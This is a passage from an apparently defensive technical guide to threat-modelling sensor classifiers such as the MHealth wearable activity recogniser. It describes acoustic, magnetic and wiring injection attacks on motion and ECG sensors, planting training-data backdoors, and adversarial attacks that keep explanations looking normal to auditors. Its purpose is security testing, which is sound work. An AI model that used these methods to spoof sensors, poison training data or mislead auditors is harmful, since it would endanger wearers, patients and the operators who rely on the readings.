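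- The filter is too weak, and the digitiser samples the fast vibration too rarely to follow it. The samples then trace a slow signal that does not exist, much as a spinning wheel on film can seem to turn slowly.
- The vibration exceeds the amplifier's range, and the amplifier cuts off one side more than the other. If a vibration between −3 and 3 units loses everything above 2, its average falls below zero. The filter removes the vibration but leaves this constant offset.

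Trippel and colleagues tested two chips of each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings, 13 gave a constant offset, and three showed neither effect. The largest false reading ranged from 0.13 g to 7.9 g, depending on the model. Both chips of each model behaved identically, so an attacker can buy a chip of the same model and study it. For the same reason, identical chips on the chest, wrist and ankle belong in one risk group. Some models responded on only one axis, so the record may need an entry for each channel.

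Gyroscopes also contain vibrating parts. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) found in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* that sound disturbed seven of 15 gyroscope models. The data sheets for three of the seven gave no resonant frequency, so a defender may have to test a chip to learn whether it is vulnerable.

A compass sensor, or magnetometer, is easier to spoof because it cannot distinguish an attacker's magnetic field from the Earth's. Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)*, note that even a phone's speaker magnet can affect its magnetometer. They treat magnetometers as immune to sound and gyroscopes as immune to magnetic fields. An attacker can therefore change three of the ankle device's nine channels with a magnetic field, at most six with sound, and all nine by altering the device's software.

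Electromagnetic interference enters through wiring. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains that wires and circuit-board traces act as unintended antennas, in which a transmitted signal induces a voltage. Analogue wiring is especially exposed because its voltage is the measurement, with no error check. Son and colleagues describe an experiment by Kune and colleagues in which false signals in the sensing wires of cardiac implants suppressed pacing or triggered defibrillation shocks. The electrocardiogram leads on the MHealth chest device are also analogue wiring.

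*PowerRadio* (2024) reports an attack that manipulates sensors from a distance by injecting signals into their shared electrical ground. Sensors on the same power supply may therefore be vulnerable together, even if they exchange no data. This matters more for industrial monitors on mains power than for battery-powered wearables. Some systems use radio signals to sense people, and interference with those signals needs separate tests, which a later section covers.

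### Disturbance and precise control

Tharayil and colleagues distinguish attacks that corrupt a sensor's readings from attacks that replace them with chosen values. An attacker who can choose values can replay a genuine recording, which a check on that sensor alone will not flag as abnormal.

Disturbance can still do serious harm. Son and colleagues used sound to make the readings of vulnerable gyroscopes vary dozens of times more than normal. One of the two drones they tested crashed in all 20 trials, although the attackers did not choose the gyroscope's readings. Against a classifier, disturbance is better suited to causing any wrong label than a particular one. It may also be enough to flood operators with alarms or delay the discovery of a fault, both of which Xu and Li list as possible aims.

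Trippel and colleagues achieved finer control, and made accelerometers' readings trace the word "WALNUT". How long they could keep control depended on the flaw. It lasted one or two seconds on the digital chips they attacked through a weak filter, because those chips sampled at slightly irregular intervals. It lasted tens of seconds on two analogue sensors with an accurate external digitiser, and indefinitely where the amplifier was at fault.

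Those seconds matter more when the classifier's window is short. At 50 readings a second, one or two seconds cover 50 to 100 readings. That is at least half of the two-second window in the recogniser of Banos and colleagues, but at most a fifth of the ten-second window that Kurniawan and colleagues use.

The attacker has even less control when the sensor is moving. The chips that traced letters were fixed to a table, but an ankle device also records the wearer's real motion, which this attacker cannot read. Suppose the true acceleration swings between −0.5 g and 1 g. If the attacker adds a constant 0.5 g, the device reports a swing between 0 g and 1.5 g. The mean, minimum and maximum each rise by 0.5 g, but the standard deviation stays the same. A test of this attack should let the attacker add such offsets and simple waveforms, but not change the readings arbitrarily.

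Simple patterns can be enough for an attack. Trippel and colleagues used sound to make a Fitbit count 3,000 false steps an hour. They also manipulated a phone's accelerometer by playing a music file through the phone's own speaker, which let them steer a toy car controlled by tilting the phone. An app with permission to play sound may therefore belong in the threat record even if it has no permission to alter sensor data.

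More recent work applies the same principles to newer products. *Siren Song* (2025) describes successful acoustic attacks on the accelerometers that extended-reality headsets use to track the wearer's head. *Banshee* (2026) describes sound attacks on the gyroscope in a camera's stabilising mount, which can make a tracking system switch to the wrong target. Xiao and colleagues caution that many attacks on sensor hardware have worked in laboratories but may be less practical elsewhere. They compare attacks by the knowledge, distance and cost involved. These factors are also good reasons to mark a row of the threat record as more or less likely.

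Several fixes exist, each with limits:

- Acoustic foam or a special housing weakens the sound. *Banshee* notes that this adds weight and cost, and that strong sound may still get through.
- An amplifier with a wider range and a better filter remove the flaws that Trippel and colleagues found, but only in new hardware.
- Software can take samples at random moments, or in pairs half a vibration apart so that the interference cancels in their average. Trippel and colleagues offer these against attacks that exploit a weak filter. They do not remove the constant offset from an overloaded amplifier.
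- A system can compare the gyroscope with the motion visible in the camera's images. If they disagree, *Banshee* proposes limiting how fast the mount can turn, which reduced the attack's success.

A fix may weaken an attack without stopping it, in which case the entry in the record changes, for example from "chosen offset" to "noise", but the row stays. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining several sensors does not fully protect a system either, so the defender should test the repaired system before deleting the row.

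### When the attacker gains access

An attacker who takes over the ankle device after training can alter the windows that the classifier receives from then on. An attacker who controlled the device while the volunteers made the training recordings could have altered every training record, but only in nine of the 23 columns. Many analyses of poisoned training data assume that the attacker corrupts a small share of the records, so guarantees for this case need a count of something other than corrupted records, which a later section describes.

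An attacker who can alter readings as the training data is collected can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the model learns. For example, the attacker might add a faint ripple to the ankle readings whenever a volunteer walks. The labels remain correct, but the model may learn to treat the ripple as evidence of walking. If the attacker later adds the ripple while someone is lying down, the model may classify the activity as walking. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor, particularly if the test recordings came from the same device and contain the ripple only when someone is walking.

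Each retraining creates this opportunity again. Xu and Li warn that a detector calibrated on old, clean data may fail quickly if poisoned data or a model update changes the classifier's internal features. If the calibration readings were themselves manipulated, the detector learns to accept the manipulation as normal. The threat record should therefore list the dates of the training recordings, each model update and each detector calibration, so that the defender can compare them with the earliest date a device might have been compromised.

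Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, use the word "backdoor" for an attack on motion-sensor classifiers that does not involve the training data. Their attacker can change neither the training data nor the model. They trained the classifiers on clean recordings and then trained a generator network to choose the change δ, as Kurniawan and colleagues did. The generator minimises

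L = L_B + λ‖δ‖²

where L_B is small when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, ‖δ‖² grows with the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between them. In the terms used here, this is an adversarial-example attack at the time of use. The paper's own background section defines a backdoor as a trigger introduced during training.

The attack was tested on three datasets. In the first, with 118 people, the classifier judged whether two recordings of walking came from the same person. The other two, MotionSense with 24 people and UCI HAR with 30, each had six activities. The attack succeeded 91% of the time on the first dataset, 98% on MotionSense and 97% on UCI HAR, with average changes of 0.22, 0.08 and 0.09 in the units of the data. Random noise with an average size of 0.5 succeeded 7%, 20% and 67% of the time. Precisely controlled changes were therefore far more effective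 than larger random ones on the first two datasets, but on UCI HAR noise alone was often enough.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about a captured sensor. The generator could change every channel, whereas an intruder who controls one device can change only some. Chathoth and Lee say that their attacker sees only the classifier's output label, but they train the generator by backpropagation, which would normally require gradients from inside the classifier. They also count misclassified samples as successes, but do not say that each one received the intended label.

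In another test, the generator was trained on recordings that were not used to train the classifier. On the walking dataset, it succeeded 54% of the time when trained on 10% of the data and 81% of the time when trained on 70%. The classifier's share of the data fell from 70% to 10% in the same comparison, so a weaker classifier may explain part of the rise.

Two defences designed to find or remove backdoors, activation clustering and pruning, did not stop the attack, which is unsurprising because the training had left no backdoor in the model. When Chathoth and Lee retrained the walking classifier on the generator's output, it reached 94.12% accuracy on those altered samples, but a new generator trained against it still succeeded 87% of the time. The experiment gives reason to worry about attackers who can change readings precisely, but it does not test what an attacker could achieve by controlling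 a sensor before training.

### A threat table for the activity recogniser

The table below applies the procedure to the three MHealth devices and their assumed phone. The entries for sound, magnetic fields and wiring are starting assumptions, which the defender should check on the actual hardware.

| Route | Risk group | Read | Write | Precision | Plausible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered ankle software | Ankle device, 9 channels | All 9 | All 9 | Any value the format allows | Remote intruder using a software flaw |
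| Altered phone software | Everything the phone relays, 23 channels | All 23 | All 23 | Any value, possibly after seeing the whole window | Malicious app, or the wearer |
| Forged ankle messages | Ankle radio link, 9 channels | If unencrypted | If unauthenticated | Any value, or a replay | Someone within radio range |
| Sound | Motion sensors within range, up to 15 channels | None | Vulnerable axes | Noise, or an offset added to real motion | Someone nearby, or an app that plays sound |
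| Magnetic field at the ankle | Ankle magnetometer, 3 channels | None | All 3 | A shift added to the Earth's field | The wearer, or someone very close |
| Interference on chest leads | Electrocardiogram, 2 channels | None | Both | Noise, or a chosen waveform after studying the wiring | Skilled attacker nearby |

Each row can be written as masks. For altered ankle software, R and W are both 1 in columns 6–14. For sound, R is 0 everywhere and W is 1 in columns 1–3, 6–11 and 15–20, or in fewer columns if tests show that some axes do not respond. If all three devices run the same flawed software, the first row covers 23 channels instead of nine.

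The attacker may be the wearer. Tharayil and colleagues cite a 2018 news report about Chinese university students who had to reach 10,000 steps a day. Some used devices that generated 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour on their phones. A wearer can also strap an accelerometer to a machine that moves it. Because the accelerometer correctly measures real motion, neither secure software nor a better chip will reveal the deception.

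A compromised phone is the most serious case because the intruder can make all 23 channels consistent, which defeats any check that compares the devices. If each device authenticated its readings to the server, the phone could no longer change them unnoticed. It could still delay or withhold readings, so the server also needs a rule for missing data.

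## Measuring how far each sensor can move the decision

The threat record shows which readings an attacker could change, but not whether changing them would alter the label. Defenders often estimate a sensor's influence by removing it and measuring the loss of accuracy, or by computing attribution scores, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Both methods describe how the model uses readings that no one has tampered with. To find out what an attacker could do through a sensor, a tester has to attack the model by changing only the readings in that sensor's risk group.

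### Accuracy with a sensor removed

A tester can keep the trained model and replace one sensor's readings with a neutral value, such as their average in the training data. The drop in accuracy shows how much this model relies on the sensor. Alternatively, the tester can train a new model without the sensor, which shows whether the other sensors would be enough on their own. The two results can differ a lot, so testers should report which method they used.

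Kurniawan and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the three MHealth devices, leaving out the other two. The table gives each model's recall, the percentage of an activity's windows that the model labels correctly.

| Activity | All three devices | Wrist only | Ankle only | Chest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100 | 100 | 88 | 48 |
| Sitting | 100 | 96 | 97 | 54 |
| Lying down | 100 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
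| Walking | 100 | 53 | 99 | 98 |
| Climbing stairs | 100 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Waist bends | 100 | 94 | 99 | 94 |
| Arm raises | 100 | 99 | 97 | 75 |
| Knee bends | 96 | 80 | 97 | 66 |
| Cycling | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Jogging | 93 | 100 | 93 | 94 |
| Running | 97 | 99 | 98 | 89 |
| Jumps | 97 | 89 | 94 | 94 |

The chest device cannot distinguish standing from sitting, presumably because the chest is upright and still in both. The wrist device misses almost half of the walking windows, although its average recall over the twelve activities is 92%. Because an average can obscure poor recall on one activity, a removal test should include separate results for each class.

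Even retraining a classifier without a sensor reveals little about how far tampering with that sensor could move the decision. Suppose two thermometers in a tank always agree, and a classifier raises an alarm when their average exceeds 80 °C. A model retrained without one of them is just as accurate, so each thermometer seems dispensable. But if the tank is at 90 °C and an attacker makes one thermometer report 60 °C, the average falls to 75 °C and the alarm doesn't go off. The removal test measures whether a second thermometer adds information, while the attack works because of the weight the classifier gives to each reading.

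### Attribution scores

Integrated gradients is a widely used attribution method for neural networks. It compares an input x with a baseline x′, a neutral input such as the average window, and gives feature i the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output for one class. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x, and the integral averages the gradient of F along that line. In practice, software adds up the gradient at perhaps 50 points. The scores of all features sum to F(x) − F(x′), so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs. A positive score means that the feature raised the output for this class, and a negative one that it lowered it. (Anyone who copies the formula from Kurniawan and colleagues should note that their version starts the line at x instead of x′, which looks like a misprint.)

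Kurniawan and colleagues computed these scores for the two people they later attacked and averaged them for each activity. For standing, the most influential channels were one magnetometer axis at the ankle and, at the wrist, two magnetometer axes and one accelerometer axis. The classifier relied on more than one device for every activity, but this did not make it hard to fool through a single device, as their attack through the ankle device, described below, shows.

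Averaging a channel's scores across windows can make an influential channel look unimportant. If an ankle channel contributes +0.6 in half of the windows and −0.6 in the other half, its average score is zero. Averaging the absolute values avoids this. Even then, the method only tests the model on inputs along the line between the baseline and a genuine window. An attacker can choose readings far from that line, where the model may behave differently.

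### The worst case for one risk group

A worst-case test takes windows that the model labels correctly and searches for a change to one risk group that alters the label. If B is the mask for that group, the search succeeds when it finds a permitted δ that makes f(x + B∘δ) differ from y or equal a chosen target. The result is the share of windows for which the search succeeds. The smallest change that worked is also worth recording, because a group that needs only a tiny change is exposed to more kinds of attacker.

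A small linear classifier shows how this differs from the other measurements. It has three inputs: an accelerometer reading a, a gyroscope reading g and a magnetometer reading m. Each is standardised, so 0 is the training average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The classifier outputs "running" while the score

s = 0.9 + 1.2a + 0.5g + 0.2m

is above zero. In the window under test all three readings are 0, so the score is 0.9. This is the margin that an attacker has to overcome.

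| Attacker controls | Weight | Largest shift within ±0.5 | Largest shift within ±3 | Reading at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 1.2 | 0.60 | 3.6 | −0.75 |
| Gyroscope | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| Magnetometer | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.6 | −4.5 |
| All three | – | 0.95 | 5.7 | −0.47 each |

A bounded attack that moves all three readings by 0.5 standard deviations shifts the score by 0.95 and flips the label. Moving only the accelerometer reading by the same amount shifts the score by 0.6, which is not enough to flip the label. These results don't show that an attacker needs every sensor, because an attacker who has captured one is not limited to half a standard deviation. If the system accepts any reading within ±3, the accelerometer or the gyroscope can flip the label alone. The magnetometer cannot, although it could in a window with a margin below 0.6.

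Every reading in this window already equals its sensor's average, so the other two measurements don't detect the danger. Replacing any reading with that average changes nothing, and integrated gradients with the average as baseline gives each sensor a score of zero.

Averaged over many windows, the gyroscope would have some importance, but not enough to cause concern. If its readings follow a standard normal distribution, their average distance from zero is about 0.8, so the gyroscope moves the score by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on average, which is less than half the margin. But an attacker can send a reading of −3, which moves the score by 1.5. Average importance in a linear model depends on the weight and the usual size of the reading, so it misses the worst case, which depends on the same weight and the most extreme reading the system accepts.

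The order of the sensors can also change. Suppose the magnetometer's readings hardly vary in normal use, so that its hardware limits lie 20 standard deviations from the average. If nothing rejects such readings, a magnet could shift the score by 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is more than accelerometer readings within ±3 can shift it. Yet the magnetometer has the smallest weight and would come last in almost any ranking by average importance.

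Nonlinear models add other ways for this to happen. A decision tree might use the magnetometer only when the accelerometer readings are ambiguous, perhaps in 2% of windows. The magnetometer's average importance is then close to zero, but it determines the label in those windows. An attacker who can choose when to act can wait for such a window.

An early experiment in the Osaka group shows how uneven the worst case can be. Tsunoda (2021), in *On an adversarial example attack by partially monitoring and tampering input features*, divided images of handwritten digits into nine blocks, treating each block as a sensor that an attacker might control. For each block, a generator network that saw only that block rewrote it to make the classifier read a 1 as a 7. The success rates, arranged as the blocks lie in the image, were:

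| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.7% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 98.9% | 19.9% |
| Bottom | 0.4% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The average is 27%, which does not describe any of the blocks well. Success also depended on the choice of classes. Tsunoda tested all 810 combinations of block, true digit and target digit, and listed 24 as highly successful, each with a rate above 70%; 18 of these used the central block. A defender should report results for each risk group and each pair of classes that matters, such as "fall" changed to "sitting".

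The success rate measured in a worst-case test is only a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve within the same budget, because the search may fail even when a successful attack exists. The rate can also overstate what a real intruder could do, because a standard gradient attack uses the whole window, including readings that the intruder cannot see. To estimate how much an attacker gains by seeing the other sensors, a tester can run the attack once with access to the whole window and once with only the captured sensor's readings, then compare the success rates.

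The test also does not measure how likely a break-in is, which has to be judged from the threat record. A sealed chest device that can flip every label may need less urgent attention than an exposed wrist device that can flip half of them.

### Explanations that an attacker can steer

Some operators check attribution scores while a system is running. If a monitor reports a fault and the explanation highlights a plausible stretch of vibration, the operator is more inclined to believe the report. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can change the label while keeping the explanation close to the original.

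An ordinary PGD attack tends to disturb the explanation because it changes almost every reading slightly. Each changed reading can get a small attribution score, and over thousands of readings these scores add up to a diffuse pattern that an auditor might notice. Wang and colleagues avoid this by first finding a few connected stretches of the recording that strongly affect both the label and the explanation. Their attack then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within those stretches, so the altered signal keeps a coherent shape. Throughout, the search minimises a loss with one term for reaching the target label and another for matching the desired explanation.

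They tested the attack on six datasets against a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another. On PAM, a dataset of physical activity recordings, they measured how well the new explanation picked out the most important 10% of the original one, with 1 as a perfect match. With the explanation method TimeX++, their attack reached its target label 61.4% of the time and scored 0.876 on this measure. PGD reached the target almost as often, at 59.7%, but scored only 0.696.

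Integrated gradients was generally harder to steer. On PAM, the match was 0.713 with the new attack, a modest gain over 0.646 with PGD. On a dataset of brain recordings from epilepsy research, explanations stayed very close to the originals, but no attack in the comparison reached the target label more than about 20% of the time.

The attacker in these tests knew the internals of both the classifier and the explanation method, and could change every channel by up to a tenth of the recording's range. An intruder on one device can change fewer channels, but often by much more, and the experiments do not cover that case. Even so, a familiar-looking explanation is poor evidence that a label is genuine. This problem does not affect a defender who computes attributions in a laboratory on recordings that nobody has tampered with.

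### An attack through the ankle device

The 2022 experiment by Kurniawan and colleagues was a first step towards a worst-case test with realistic limits on what the attacker sees. A generator network altered the ankle readings without seeing the chest or wrist readings. It had been trained with an estimator that filled in those hidden values.

Training the estimator involves a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell estimated readings from real ones. The two networks train in turn. The discriminator improves at spotting estimates, and the estimator improves at producing ones that pass. Once the estimator is ready, it turns each ankle recording from the intended victims into a complete window x̂. The generator then learns to minimise the average of

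ℓ(f(x̂ + B∘G(B∘x̂)), C)

where C is the label that the attacker wants and the loss ℓ is small when the model f outputs it. During the attack itself the estimator is no longer needed. G reads the real ankle signal and produces the changes directly, without a fresh search for each window.

Kurniawan and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge. With full knowledge, the generator trained on the victims' real chest and wrist readings, although it had no access to them during the attack. In the other two cases, it trained on estimates from a model fitted to either five or three other people. Reducing the number of people from five to three raised the model's mean squared error from 20.00 to 35.61 for running, but only from 25.57 to 28.18 for standing.

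When the attacker had full knowledge, every attempt to turn arm raises into knee bends succeeded. Turning jogging into running was much harder, but the attack succeeded more than half of the time for every pair of activities. Success fell with the five-person estimator and again with the three-person one, though unevenly across pairs. With only three people's data, the attack still usually turned arm raises into walking, but it mostly failed to turn them into jogging or jumping.

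Attribution scores for the altered windows suggest why. When the target label was walking, the ankle readings had the largest influence on the new label. The attacker knows and controls these readings, so errors in estimating the other devices' readings did little to weaken the attack. In other cases, the unaltered chest and wrist readings contributed heavily to the false label, because the attacker had moved the ankle readings to a region where unaltered readings from the other devices supported the wrong activity. This works only if the attacker can predict those other readings well.

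The altered windows had attribution scores unlike those of real walking or jogging. This difference might help a detector, but Kurniawan and colleagues warn against relying on it because an attacker could also train the generator to produce realistic signals.

The results have several limits. The generator trained on ankle recordings from the same two people it attacked, so the results apply to an intruder who has been listening for a while rather than one who has just broken in. The paper gives a perturbation budget of ε = 0.3 but doesn't state how the readings were scaled, so the physical size of the changes is unknown. The experiment attacked only through the ankle device, which had the best average recall on its own, so it shows that one device can be enough for an attack but provides no basis for ranking the devices.

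### Attacks on one type of sensor

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (December 2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, attempts to rank the sensors. It divides the 23 MHealth channels into eight groups by sensor type and position, such as the ankle accelerometer or the wrist magnetometer. It attacks up to 50 windows for each group and each of the twelve target activities, giving about 600 attempts per group and 4,800 in all.

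Each attempt begins with a version of PGD that uses momentum and tries three random starting points. If this fails, the method switches to a Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the target label. PGD alone reached the target in 89.15% of attempts, a plain Carlini–Wagner attack in 51.27%, and the combination in 96.46%.

The results by sensor were:

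| Type of sensor | Positions | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | Chest, wrist, ankle | 97.83%, 99.50%, 99.83% |
| Gyroscope | Wrist, ankle | 96.67–99.00% |
| Electrocardiogram | Chest | 92.33% |
| Magnetometer | Wrist, ankle | 91.00–95.50% |

The target activity also mattered. Attacks aimed at stair climbing, knee bends or jumps always succeeded, while those aimed at sitting, lying down or walking succeeded 87% to 92% of the time. For sitting and lying down, success ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the sensor.

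These attacks had a large advantage over the one from Osaka because they used gradients computed from the complete window, so the attacker effectively saw every sensor while changing only one. The models and budgets also differed, so the higher success rates do not show that a single sensor type is more dangerous than a whole device. The best possible attack on the ankle device must succeed at least as often as the best attack on its accelerometer alone, because the attacker can always leave the other six channels unchanged. If a test finds a lower rate for the whole device than for one of its sensors, the search for attacks needs improvement.

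According to the preprint, each channel runs from 0 to 1 and PGD may change any reading by up to ε = 0.6, which is enough to take a mid-range reading to either extreme. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit. Allowing changes this large is reasonable for a captured sensor, but it does not fit the preprint's description of the attacks as stealthy.

The claim of stealth rests on an average change of "1.7% of total range". This is 23.1, the Euclidean norm of the change over a whole window, divided by 1,359.75, the range of the data. The two numbers are not comparable, because the range applies to a single reading. A three-axis sensor supplies 1,500 readings to a ten-second window, and changing each by 0.6, PGD's limit, gives a norm of 0.6 × √1,500 ≈ 23.2. The average attack was therefore about as large as PGD allows.

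Data scaled from 0 to 1 cannot have a range of 1,359.75, so the model may have received unscaled readings. In that case, ε = 0.6 would mean 0.6 m/s² for an accelerometer, about a sixteenth of gravity, and a very different amount for a magnetometer. The attacks on accelerometers would then be more alarming than they first appear, because such small changes were enough. But the ranking would mean little, because ε would allow a different amount of change for each type of sensor. Someone would have to check the code to find out.

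The preprint is also inconsistent about which sensors are most vulnerable. According to its list of contributions, electrocardiogram and single-axis sensors are more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors. But in its results the electrocardiogram is among the least vulnerable, and MHealth has no single-axis sensors. The preprint also gives the model's accuracy without an attack as 94.3% in one place and 98.22% in another.

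The preprint reports that the gap between the ankle accelerometer and the wrist magnetometer is statistically significant, but the test windows come from only two people and neighbouring windows share 90% of their readings. The 600 attempts therefore carry much less information than 600 independent ones would. The finding that one sensor type often suffices is more believable than the ranking of the sensors, since even the lowest success rate was 91%.

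### Whether an attack carries over

The same preprint applied changes designed for one sensor to another, without altering the model. Between sensors of the same type, such as the chest and wrist accelerometers, 28% to 42% of the changes still produced the target label, compared with about 3% between sensors of different types.

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* concludes that redundant sensors are a promising defence. Low transfer of attacks between sensors does not support this by itself, because an attacker who takes over the wrist magnetometer can compute a new change for it instead of reusing one made for the ankle accelerometer. The model under attack already had seven other sensor groups that the attacker did not control, and they did not prevent success rates above 90%. Extra sensors may still help if the system compares their readings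 (see the section on consistency checks).

In another kind of transfer, an attacker who lacks the target model builds the attack on a substitute. Sah and Ghasemzadeh, in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), studied this with accelerometer data from three activity datasets, including MHealth. They varied what the substitute and the target had in common. The targeted attacks were always meant to produce the label "sitting".

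When six types of model had trained on the same data, attacks built on a neural network often made the others give a wrong label. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, succeeded less often, reaching 76% at best. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted them better than the other models on two of the three datasets. When the model used to build the attack and the model attacked had trained on different people, untargeted attacks still transferred but targeted ones failed.

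Sah and Ghasemzadeh also trained models on data from single body positions in MHealth. In the best case, attacks built on a wrist model made a chest model misclassify more than 90% of the time. Targeted attacks made it output "sitting" up to 80% of the time. Attacks built on a chest model worked less well against an ankle model, where untargeted attacks succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time and targeted attacks almost never did. Targeted attacks built on an ankle model also failed against a wrist model.

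They attribute the difference to distance, because the wrist and chest are closer together than either is to the ankle. They also argue that attacks transfer when two models have learned similar features, in which case each model should classify the other's data accurately. The measured accuracies give this second explanation little support. The chest model labelled 23.58% of the wrist windows correctly and the wrist model 19.89% of the ankle windows, a small difference that hardly explains why targeted success rose as high as 80% in one case and stayed near zero in the other. With only three pairs of positions and one target label, the cause remains uncertain.

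Transfer between datasets was even weaker. Attacks built on a waist-worn phone dataset never produced the chosen label on an MHealth model, and they caused an error of any kind at most 40.23% of the time, even with a budget of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. On another pair of datasets, attacks with the largest budget caused errors up to 82.52% of the time, but attacks produced the chosen label at most 11.70% of the time.

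An outsider with the wrong data therefore finds it hard to choose the classifier's label, but not always to cause an error. A transferred attack is an unreliable way for a defender to measure how far a sensor can move the decision, because a low result may only mean that the substitute model matched the real one poorly. The defender has the real model and can attack it directly.

### Several devices at once

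Networks of simple sensors often send their readings to a fusion centre, which combines them into one decision. In *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated such a network with 20 devices, using a support vector machine to make a yes-or-no decision. The readings came from two normal distributions, one for each answer, with settings that varied slightly between devices.

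The attacker controls some of the devices and sees the centre's past decisions, but does not know how the centre makes them. The attacker watches 2,000 rounds and trains a neural network to predict the centre's decision from the controlled devices alone. In later rounds, the attacker uses this network to predict the coming decision and alters the controlled readings to push the centre the other way. The attacker tries to act only when the situation is uncertain and the honest devices are least likely to outvote the false ones, using the network's confidence as a guide.

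When an attacker controlled 8 of the 20 devices, 83% of attacks changed the decision at a confidence threshold of 0.7, and 72% did at a threshold of 0.75. The rate approached 100% as the attacker controlled more devices.

The 83% counts only the rounds in which the attacker chose to act. If it acted in one round in ten, it would change 8.3% of all decisions. Luo and colleagues do not report how often it acts, and they contradict themselves about whether it acts above or below the threshold, so the overall damage is unclear. The data are simulated, and eight devices are 40% of the network, more than the "small part" the paper describes. Still, the study shows that an attacker can do well without knowing the centre's decision rule, as long as it can see the centre's decisions.

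It does not show which eight devices would be worst to lose. To find out, a tester would have to search over subsets, and their number grows quickly. From n devices, there are

n! / (k! (n − k)!)

ways to choose k. For 20 devices this gives 20 single devices, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, but 125,970 sets of eight. There are more than a million subsets of any size, and each extra device doubles the total.

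The time needed per subset limits how many subsets can be tested in practice. At the 2.42 seconds per attempt reported in the 2025 preprint, 600 attempts on one subset take 24 minutes. Testing all seven combinations of the three MHealth devices would take about three hours. With 20 devices, testing every set of up to three would take 23 days on one machine, and testing every set of eight would take nearly six years.

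If the attacker can change each feature independently, a linear model requires no search to find the k devices that can together shift the score the most. The most each device can shift the score is the sum, over its features, of the weight times the largest permitted change in the harmful direction. The worst set is the k devices with the largest sums.

This shortcut can fail when devices interact. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and a tester measures these largest shifts:

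| Devices controlled | Largest shift |
|---|---|
| Chest | 0.4 |
| Wrist | 0.1 |
| Ankle | 0.1 |
| Chest and wrist | 0.5 |
| Chest and ankle | 0.5 |
| Wrist and ankle | 1.0 |

A greedy search starts with the best single device and keeps adding whichever device helps most. Here it picks the chest first, reaches only 0.5 with two devices, and so finds no pair that can flip the label. But the wrist and ankle together can flip it, perhaps because the model ignores unusual limb movement unless it appears in the data from both devices. A greedy search is useful for finding dangerous sets in a large network, but when it finds none, the sets it skipped may still be dangerous.

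A defender can use the threat record to narrow the search. If the 20 devices come from four suppliers and the main concern is a compromised update server, there are only 15 combinations of suppliers to test. Once a set of devices can flip the decision for a window, every larger set that contains it can too, so the defender can skip those sets for that window. For larger networks, a sensible plan is to test all single risk groups and pairs, then use greedy and random searches for bigger sets.

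The tester also has to decide whether the attacker controls the same devices throughout. Suppose each of three devices can flip the decisions for a different third of the windows. A real intruder who has taken over one device cannot switch to another between windows, so they succeed 33% of the time. If the tester chooses the device separately for each window, the attack succeeds 100% of the time. This is the figure to compare with a guarantee that no single device can change a decision, because such a guarantee has to hold whichever device is compromised.

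## Testing classifiers that read wireless signals

Some classifiers use a radio receiver as their sensor. They may recognise people and movements from how bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, or recognise a device by small imperfections in its transmissions. All the features usually come from one receiver, so an intruder who takes it over can change them all. An attacker who has only a transmitter can disturb many features at once but can rarely set a single one to a chosen value, so the two kinds of attacker need different tests.

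### Recognising movement from channel state information

Wi-Fi spreads each packet over many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. The packet includes pilot symbols, a fixed pattern stored in every receiver. On subcarrier k, the receiver gets

rₖ = hₖsₖ + nₖ

where sₖ is the pilot, nₖ is noise and hₖ is the channel gain, the effect of the surroundings on the signal. Dividing rₖ by sₖ gives an estimate of hₖ. It is a complex number: its amplitude measures how much the signal weakened on the way, and its phase measures how far the wave's cycle shifted. The estimates for all subcarriers, antennas and packets make up the channel state information (CSI).

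A person in the room reflects part of the signal. As they move, the length of the reflected path changes, so the reflected wave alternately reinforces and cancels the direct wave. Walking and falling produce different patterns in the CSI, which a classifier can learn.

A feature is usually the amplitude of one subcarrier at one antenna in one packet. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) uses UT-HAR, a dataset of seven activities. Each window has 3 antennas, 30 subcarriers and 250 packets, which gives 22,500 features. Other systems add the phases, after removing hardware offsets, or compute quantities such as the frequency shift that motion produces.

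### Recognising a device by its imperfections

Radio fingerprinting relies on manufacturing differences between transmitters, such as an oscillator that runs slightly fast or an amplifier that distorts strong signals a little more. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as a lightweight way to authenticate small connected devices.

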